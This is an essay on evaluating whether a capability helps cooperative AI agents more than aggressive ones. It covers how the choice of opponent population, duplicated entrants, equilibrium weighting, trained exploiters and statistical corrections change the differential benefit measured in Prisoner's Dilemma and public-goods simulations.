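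The answer also depends on how players are arranged in space. *Second-order freeriding on antisocial punishment restores the effectiveness of prosocial punishment* (2017) describes a model in which players interact with their neighbours, so cooperators can survive by forming clusters. Where this clustering is enough to sustain cooperation, antisocial punishment does not undermine it, because defectors that leave the punishing to others avoid the payoff loss from punishing. But García and Traulsen (2019), in *Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space*, again allowed every strategy. They found that coordinated punishment could emerge from individual decisions, but that antisocial and opportunistic behaviour limited its stability.

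Punishment affects cooperation by lowering its targets' payoffs, which changes whom others copy. Measuring *D* in a fixed population would miss most of this effect. In a game played once, a fine brings the punisher no immediate return. A cooperative punisher loses 1 point for each defector in its group, and an antisocial punisher loses 1 point for each cooperator. *D* is therefore the number of cooperators minus the number of defectors among the other players who join. It is positive in a mostly cooperative group merely because the antisocial punisher has more players to punish.

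The effect also appears outside punishment. García and Traulsen also compare a set of three strategies (always cooperate, always defect and tit-for-tat) with the full set of strategies that respond to the partner's last move. The full set has eight strategies, since each specifies a first move, a reply to cooperation and a reply to defection. Using only the first three modestly overestimates cooperation, and the calculations with these three in earlier sections have the same bias. The choice of entrants also mattered in Axelrod's first tournament, where two weak "kingmakers" largely determined the ranking of the leading programs.

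The set of strategies a language model generates also depends partly on chance. When Zúñiga Bolívar completed the set of self-revised strategies for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the attitude that most often took over from an equal start changed from neutral to cooperative. In the corrected paper, Zúñiga Bolívar limits the conclusions to the strategies generated for the study. Generating a second independent set for each model would show how much the results vary.

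### Which new strategies can appear?

Starting with more strategies doesn't make the answer conclusive if new ones can arise later. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (García and van Veelen, 2018) explains why no strategy prevails permanently when the number of rounds is uncertain, another round is likely enough, and the set of possible strategies is unrestricted.

Their argument concerns Nash equilibria. A strategy is a Nash equilibrium if nobody can gain by abandoning it while everyone else keeps it. Tit-for-tat is one when another round is likely enough, and so is always defecting. A single defector among tit-for-tat players does worse than they do, so it can't invade directly. But it can invade indirectly, in two steps:

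1. An unconditional cooperator appears among the tit-for-tat players. Everyone cooperates, so it earns exactly what they earn, and its share can grow by chance.
2. When there are enough unconditional cooperators, a defector can exploit them and spread.

In the ten-round game used earlier, where the players don't know which round is last, a defector earns 14 points from a tit-for-tat player and 50 from an unconditional cooperator. The other players earn 30 from one another. A defector can therefore invade once unconditional cooperators make up more than about 44% of the population.

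Cooperation can also return indirectly. In a population of constant defectors, a "suspicious" version of tit-for-tat, which defects first and then copies its partner, scores as well as the defectors do. If it drifts to more than about 11% of the population in the ten-round game, a strategy that cooperates for two rounds before copying its partner can invade. The invader loses the first round against a suspicious player, but the two then cooperate for the remaining nine.

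The instability that García and van Veelen describe affects simple and sophisticated strategies alike. For any equilibrium, some sequence of new strategies leads away from it, so a more sophisticated cooperator will eventually be displaced too. In their simulations, strategies were small machines, and mutations could add or delete a state, change the move in a state, or change the rule for moving between states. Populations moved repeatedly between cooperation and defection. In García and van Veelen's earlier work, indirect invasions accounted for more than 80% of the moves away from equilibrium in populations above 500, and for up to 100% in populations of 1,000.

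They conclude that the way agents explore new strategies matters more for cooperation than how sophisticated those strategies are. The argument for instability is strong, but it doesn't show that capabilities are unimportant, because a skill could make cooperative periods last longer without making them permanent. If all the tit-for-tat players can recognise defectors, for example, a defector earns only 10 points from each of them. It then can't invade until unconditional cooperators reach 50% of the population instead of 44%, so recognition makes this indirect invasion harder but still possible.

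The first step also assumes that tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation earn exactly the same payoff, which may not be true of real agents. If reciprocating lowers an agent's payoff, for example because it requires memory, unconditional cooperators earn slightly more and spread by selection instead of by chance. García and Traulsen describe a model of this kind that still produced cycles. But if a few defectors are always present, tit-for-tat players earn slightly more than unconditional cooperators, which works against the drift toward unconditional cooperation.

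The size of mutations may also matter. *Strict or Graduated Punishment?* describes a model in which a mutant's tendency to punish is usually close to its parent's, so a non-punisher's offspring might punish a little but would rarely become a severe punisher. The paper suggests that the dynamics could differ from those in models where mutants jump between fixed strategies. It leaves antisocial punishment in such a model for future work.

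The Moran simulations of self-revision had no mutation, so an attitude that died out could not return. Willis and colleagues also had agents draw a new strategy for every match, to prevent selection among strategies with the same attitude. An unusually effective aggressive program therefore could not displace weaker aggressive ones, as it might if users could copy it directly. The takeover rates show which attitude takes over first from a given starting population, but provide little evidence of how long it would stay dominant.

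To test whether a capability helps cooperators in the long run, researchers would have to let new strategies appear and run the simulation for many cycles. They should report the average time spent in cooperation with and without the capability, under more than one mutation rule. Some early simulations were too short for this. According to García and van Veelen, most runs in a 1993 study that reported the emergence of cooperation stopped after 200 generations, too soon to see whether cooperation would collapse, while a 1991 study of longer memories ran for up to 90,000 generations.

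### Duplicated entrants

A tester can also change the population by accident. If two entrants in a tournament behave the same way, that behaviour counts twice in every other agent's average score, even though the second entrant adds no new information.

In the self-revision tables, ChatGPT-4o's cooperative and neutral strategies earned almost the same payoffs, differing by at most 0.01 points a round before revision and 0.02 after it. Weighting the three attitudes equally therefore gives one kind of behaviour two thirds of the weight, and the differential benefit is −0.09. If the cooperative and neutral attitudes share half the weight and aggressive opponents have the other half, it becomes 0.08.

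| How the opponents are counted | Aggressive share | ChatGPT-4o's *D* |
|---|---|---|
| Three attitudes, equal weight | 33% | −0.09 |
| Cooperative and neutral counted as one type | 50% | 0.08 |
| Three attitudes, with a second copy of the aggressive agent | 50% | 0.08 |
| Three attitudes, with a second copy of the neutral agent | 25% | −0.16 |

Copying an agent can therefore push the average either way. ChatGPT-4o's result under equal weights is negative only if neutral opponents are treated as a separate kind. Merging them with cooperative opponents changes Claude 3.5 Sonnet's *D* from −0.47 to −0.26 and GPT-5.4 Mini's from −0.35 to −0.21, so both stay negative. The case for merging is also weaker in those two models, because self-revised strategies earned noticeably different payoffs against cooperative and neutral opponents.

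Duplication has a similar effect on simulations with mutation. If each new mutant is equally likely to be any listed strategy, a type listed under two names arises twice as often. García and Traulsen make a related criticism of the four-strategy punishment model, in which two strategies contribute and only one defects. Without selection, contributors would make up 50% of that population on average, compared with 44% in the nine-strategy version and 33% in the full set. Cooperation rates from different strategy sets are therefore comparable only after allowing for these baselines.

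Copies can also make a result look more precise than it is. Suppose a tester measures *D* against 10 different opponents and then enters each of them four times. Treating the 40 entries as independent opponents would cut the standard error by about half, even though the tester has learned nothing about how the agent would do against other opponents. Extra matches against the same opponent only reduce the effect of luck in that pairing.

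Repeated entries are appropriate when they reflect how common a strategy actually is in the population. If four fifths of the agents in a market run on the same model, that model should have four fifths of the weight. Repeated entries are a problem when they reflect only how many similar programs people happened to submit or how many labels the tester used. Exact copies are easy to remove, but near-copies, such as the cooperative and neutral strategies, require weighting opponents by how differently they behave.

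## How should the population be chosen and the uncertainty reported?

The differential benefit *D* can change sign with the population, so a tester has to justify the choice of population as carefully as the measurements. For example, in ChatGPT-4o's self-revision results for noiseless games, *D* was 0.59 points a round against aggressive opponents, −0.49 against cooperative ones and −0.37 against neutral ones.

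### Equal, observed and random shares

The simplest method gives every type of opponent the same weight, which makes *D* −0.09 here. It requires no knowledge of real agents, and other researchers can easily repeat it. But it treats the tester's list of types as a population, so the result shifts when someone adds a near-copy of an existing type.

A developer who knows where an agent will work can instead count the types of agent or person already there, but the resulting shares are also estimates. If a tester classifies 100 deployed agents and finds half of them aggressive and half cooperative, *D* is 0.05. The aggressive share has a standard error of 5 percentage points, which alone gives *D* a standard error of about 0.05, so the sign of *D* is uncertain even if the payoffs are exact. Classifying real agents is also hard, because one that has always cooperated may be an exploiter waiting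 for a better opportunity. The count also goes out of date as people replace their agents.

A third method is to draw many mixes at random and calculate *D* in each. If every mix of the three attitudes is equally likely, *D* is positive in 34% of mixes for ChatGPT-4o, 9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 7% for GPT-5.4 Mini. Because *D* is linear in the shares, its average over all these mixes is the same as its value with equal weights, so random mixing adds information only about the spread. The 34% assumes that real populations are spread evenly over the possible mixes, which nobody has shown, so it can't be read as the chance that self-revision will favour cooperators in practice. Random draws are more informative when they also vary which strategies take part, as in the tournaments by Glynatsi and colleagues.

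### Equilibrium weights

A tester can also calculate which mix of strategies self-interested players might settle into. *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024) surveys two decades of work on this method. The tester simulates combinations of strategies, records the average payoffs in a table, and looks for a Nash equilibrium among the listed strategies. The tester then adds promising new strategies and repeats these steps. To evaluate a particular agent, the tester can measure its payoff when the others play the equilibrium strategies.

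In the survey's example, three bidders compete in three auctions, and each bids 30%, 50% or 70% of what the next item would add to the value of its purchases. After 10,000 simulations of each combination, the only equilibrium in which each bidder sticks to one strategy had everyone bidding 30%. The method gives no weight to strategies that players would have a reason to abandon. The two "kingmakers" in Axelrod's first tournament may have been such strategies. However, the method can require many simulations. Three interchangeable players with three strategies make 10 combinations, but twelve players choosing among the four agents of the basic design would make 455.

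Many games also have several equilibria. Using ChatGPT-4o's payoffs without self-revision, and leaving out neutral strategies, there are three equilibria in which both players use the same mix:

| Equilibrium population | *D* |
|---|---|
| All cooperative | −0.49 |
| 78% aggressive, 22% cooperative | 0.35 |
| All aggressive | 0.59 |

With the self-revised payoffs, cooperative strategies earn more against both kinds of opponent, so the only equilibrium is all cooperative. Self-revision eliminated both equilibria that contained aggressive agents, yet *D* is −0.49 in the all-cooperative equilibrium, which suggests that self-revision favours aggressive agents. A tester who uses equilibrium weights should therefore report how the capability changes the equilibria as well as *D* within them.

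Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, proposed Nash averaging, which uses equilibrium weights to stop duplicated entrants from affecting a ranking. In their example, agent A nearly always beats B, B nearly always beats C, and C nearly always beats A. They score each pairing by the logarithm of the odds of winning, so a 99% chance of winning counts as 4.6 and a 99% chance of losing as −4.6. Then they add an exact copy of C:

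| | Simple average | Simple average with a second C | Nash weight | Nash weight with a second C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | −1.15 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| **B** | 0 | 1.15 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| **C** | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/6 for each copy |

With simple averages, B now looks best only because it beats both copies of C. The Nash weights come from a game in which two players each pick an agent to compete for them. The weights are the mix of picks that nobody can beat on average. If several mixes qualify, the method uses the most even one. The two copies of C then split C's original weight of one third, and every agent's weighted average stays at zero.

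The weights can be unstable. In another example by Balduzzi and colleagues, a tiny change in the scores moves the weights from an even split between two agents to 100% on one of them, so noise in the payoffs could change the sign of *D* under such weights. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) objects that if copies of a task make no difference, a tester cannot give important tasks more weight, and that the final assessment may rest on only a few tasks. The first objection also applies to opponents when the number of copies reflects how common a strategy really is.

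Nash averaging also requires one player's gain to be the other's loss, which rules out the Prisoner's Dilemma. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) removes that restriction. The method considers joint plans that assign a strategy to every player, where no player could gain on average by always using one fixed strategy instead. It chooses the plan under which such a switch would lower a player's payoff the most, then rates each strategy by how much a player's payoff would change by switching to it. Marris and colleagues prove that the ratings are unique and that adding a copy of a strategy leaves them unchanged.

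Deviation ratings give ChatGPT-4o's unrevised aggressive and cooperative strategies the same score, −0.20. In the plan behind these ratings, both players are aggressive 78% of the time and both are cooperative the rest of the time. Marris and colleagues say that plans of this kind tend to have high payoffs, but two aggressive players earn only 1.81 points each, compared with 3.00 each for two cooperative players. Deviation ratings solve the problem of duplicates, but they are a poor guide to which population a tester should expect or want.

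### The worst case and trained exploiters

A cautious tester can report the lowest *D* found against any type of opponent. In two-player games, if that value is positive, *D* is positive for any mix of those types. ChatGPT-4o's lowest *D* is −0.49, against cooperative opponents. The population with the lowest *D* is often not the one in which cooperators earn least. For example, ChatGPT-4o's cooperative strategies earned least against aggressive opponents, where *D* was highest.

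Wellman and colleagues point out that worst-case assumptions are usually unrealistic outside zero-sum games, because other players have interests of their own. The lowest of several noisy estimates also tends to be too low. If the true *D* were zero against each of ten opponents, and each estimate had a standard error of 0.1, the lowest estimate would average about −0.15.

A fixed set of exploiters tests an agent only against tricks their designers thought of. The tester can instead search for a strategy that exploits this particular agent, and the search can be complete if the agent follows a simple rule. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* finds the best response to scripted partners by trying every possible sequence of a player's ten moves. The ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma has only 1,024 such sequences, so the same search would quickly find that the best response to tit-for-tat is to defect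 only in the last round.

Against a language-model agent, the tester would have to train an exploiter by trial and error, and a failure to find a weakness might only mean that the training was too short. The tester should train a separate exploiter against each version of the cooperator, with the same amount of training for each. An exploiter trained only against the version without the capability might do badly against the other version simply because it had never faced it. All four agents should then face all the trained exploiters, since *D* requires them to have the same partners. The result shows how well a capability holds up under deliberate attack, but not how it would affect agents in an ordinary population.

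### Does the test population resemble real agents?

Even if the shares are right, the simulated agents may not behave like the agents or people they stand for. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with people who had played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma on networks. In each round, each player made the same move towards all its neighbours. The researchers called the moves "green" and "brown" to make the models less likely to recognise the game.

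They first tested nine open-weight models on a regular grid, where each player had four neighbours. Llama 4 came closest to the human average, so they used it for the main comparison, which also included an uneven network whose players had between 2 and 16 neighbours:

| | Average cooperation | Standard deviation across players |
|---|---|---|
| **Grid: people** | 36.8% | 17.0 points |
| **Grid: Llama 4 agents** | 29.1% | 6.9 points |
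| **Uneven network: people** | 40.5% | 15.8 points |
| **Uneven network: Llama 4 agents** | 31.4% | 14.8 points |

Cooperation declined early and then levelled off among both people and the agents on the grid, but part of this similarity comes from having picked the best match out of nine models. The agents varied much less than people did and reacted differently to their neighbours. After defecting, their response to cooperating neighbours was the opposite of people's. Replacing 20% of the agents with players that moved at random improved the match in some respects, but the agents still followed different rules from people.

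Those rules matter for *D* because a tester who matches only the average cooperation rate could get its sign wrong. In the ten-round game with an unknown last round, a population of half constant cooperators and half constant defectors cooperates on 50% of its moves, and the differential benefit (*D*) of recognising a partner's strategy is 0.5. A population of 69% tit-for-tat players and 31% constant defectors also cooperates on 50% of its moves, but *D* is −10.8.

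A human benchmark is most relevant where agents will deal with people. For encounters between AI agents, the tester needs to know how deployed models behave. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* tested five production models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, in a six-player game. Each player starts with 40 units and contributes 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the group contributes less than 120 units in total, all the players risk losing what they kept.

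Four of the five models contributed about an equal share at every positive level of risk. Four also contributed when there was no risk, although this could not help anyone. In 1,000 games with scripted partners, the models played the exact best response in only 186, and in all of those the best response was to contribute an equal share. The models did react to their partners, since the type of partner explained 69% to 92% of the variation in four models' contributions. But they did not react as payoff-maximisers would, so equilibrium weights are a doubtful forecast of how such models behave.

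Mixing models produced failures that single-model groups had not shown. Groups of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents always reached the target, but only 11 of 30 groups did when one Qwen3-235B agent replaced a Gemini agent, largely because Qwen often contributed nothing in the last round. At moderate and high risk, simulated selection favoured Qwen in a population of six agents but Gemini in populations of seven or eight.

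The evidence comes from one game with ten runs per condition, and the prompt affected some results. When the researchers used neutral wording and told the agents that only their own payoff mattered, Claude Haiku 4.5's average contribution at zero risk fell from 20.9 units to 0.3. A test population should therefore use the models, prompts and group sizes expected in deployment. Before measuring *D*, the tester should check that the simulated agents resemble real ones in how much they cooperate on average, how much individuals vary, and how they respond to cooperation and defection.

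### More runs or more strategies?

A takeover rate near 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points with 100 simulation runs and 2.2 with 500. These standard errors include only the random variation between runs, not the variation from drawing a particular set of 25 strategies per attitude. Zúñiga Bolívar acknowledges this limitation and did not resample the strategies.

Suppose the true takeover rate varies between sets of strategies with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. This figure is only an illustration, since the studies did not measure it. The total standard error for a takeover rate near 50% would then be:

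| Design | Standard error |
|---|---|
| One set of strategies, 100 runs | 9.4 points |
| One set of strategies, 500 runs | 8.3 points |
| Four independent sets, 125 runs each | 4.6 points |

Five times as many runs would barely help, while dividing the same 500 runs among four sets would nearly halve the error.

If generating new sets is too expensive, a tester can estimate the error by resampling the strategies already collected, a method called the bootstrap:

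1. Record the payoff of every strategy against every other, with and without the capability.
2. From each attitude's 25 strategies, draw 25 at random, allowing repeats. If each revised strategy began as one of the originals, keep the two versions together.
3. Use the drawn strategies as both players and opponents, leaving out matches between copies of the same strategy, and recalculate *D*.
4. Repeat this 2,000 times. The range that contains the middle 95% of the results is an approximate confidence interval.

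For self-revision, this requires no new calls to a language model because the strategies are already programs. The tester can also rerun the population simulation with each new draw to get an interval for the takeover rate.

Resampling cannot reveal strategies that the model didn't write. If a model writes a highly effective exploiter 2% of the time, a set of 25 has a 60% chance of containing none. Resampling also fails when the strategies are all alike, as Qwen3-Max's nearly were before self-revision, because every draw produces the same result and the interval has zero width. Even 25 identical strategies are consistent with a model that writes something different up to 11% of the time. It is therefore worth generating at least one new set of strategies, especially for the exploiters.

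### Noisy payoffs and repeated tests

Payoff tables contain errors because some matches involve random moves and language models may respond differently to the same prompt. A small error can move the equilibria and crossing points considerably, so the tester should recalculate them for each resampled table. In the ten-round game, for example, tit-for-tat scores 1 point less than a constant defector when both face a defector. If a tester measured that difference as 0.5 or 1.5, the population share above which tit-for-tat spreads would appear to be 3.0% or 8.6% instead of 5.9%.

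Wellman and colleagues describe ways to estimate payoffs for strategy combinations that nobody has simulated, but these shortcuts add further error. When they added a fourth strategy to the auction example, averaging the payoffs of the two nearest strategies gave 47.85 for one combination, while 10,000 simulations gave 50.48.

The tester also has to count independent observations correctly. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* treats each game as one observation because the six players in a game share the same history. Counting every player separately would make the sample look six times as large.

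Testing many models, prompts and populations will produce some false positives. With 120 independent comparisons at the usual 5% level, a tester should expect about six even if no real differences exist. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. The Holm version is less strict. It compares the smallest of *m* p-values with 5%/*m*, the next with 5%/(*m* − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

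Zúñiga Bolívar used the Holm correction to compare four models in pairs, based on how often aggressive agents took over without self-revision. Three of the six differences were significant, all involving Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose aggressive agents took over in 14% of runs compared with 2% for each of the others. The largest difference was more than seven standard errors. But the standard errors measured only variation between simulation runs, so even after correcting for multiple comparisons, the results don't show whether new strategies would produce the same differences.

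Stating hypotheses in advance prevents a tester from choosing them after seeing the results. Zúñiga Bolívar stated four, including that newer models would cope better with noise. Noise lowered the rate of cooperative takeover by an average of 6 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 13 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The difference of 7 points had a standard error of about 7.8, so Zúñiga Bolívar treats the improvement as unconfirmed.

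Zúñiga Bolívar chose not to rerun the older model under the new procedure, arguing that adding one experiment to settle one hypothesis would let the results guide the analysis. That seems too strict, because a rerun would be sound if the researcher announced it beforehand and published the result whatever it was.

The plan for a test of differential benefit should also fix the population in advance. With ChatGPT-4o's payoffs, a tester who waited to see the results could change the sign of the difference in benefit by choosing 50% aggressive opponents instead of 40%. The plan should name the main population, the main outcome, and the smallest difference that would matter in practice.

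### What a report should contain

A reader should be able to recalculate *D* for a different population and judge how far to trust it. That requires at least the following:

- The report should give the payoffs of all four agents against each type of opponent, in their original units, and not only an index that combines them.
- A graph should show *D* across the plausible mixes, with a confidence interval that allows for the choice of strategies, and mark where the sign changes. Group games need several group sizes as well.
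- The partners' payoffs and total welfare should appear beside the differential benefit. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Grok 4.20 both reached the target in every game among copies of themselves, but Gemini agents kept an expected 20.0 units each and Grok agents only 5.0, because Grok went on contributing after the target was met.
- A check on disposition should show how each agent treats partners that it can safely exploit, before and after it gains the capability. It should also include situations in which cooperating helps nobody, to distinguish an agent that seeks mutual gain from one that cooperates out of habit.
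- The report should say who wrote or trained the exploiters, and whether the developers had seen them. As with the Concordia Contest's unseen scenarios, some exploiters should stay hidden until the agents are final. If the developers then change an agent in response to the results, the next test needs new exploiters.
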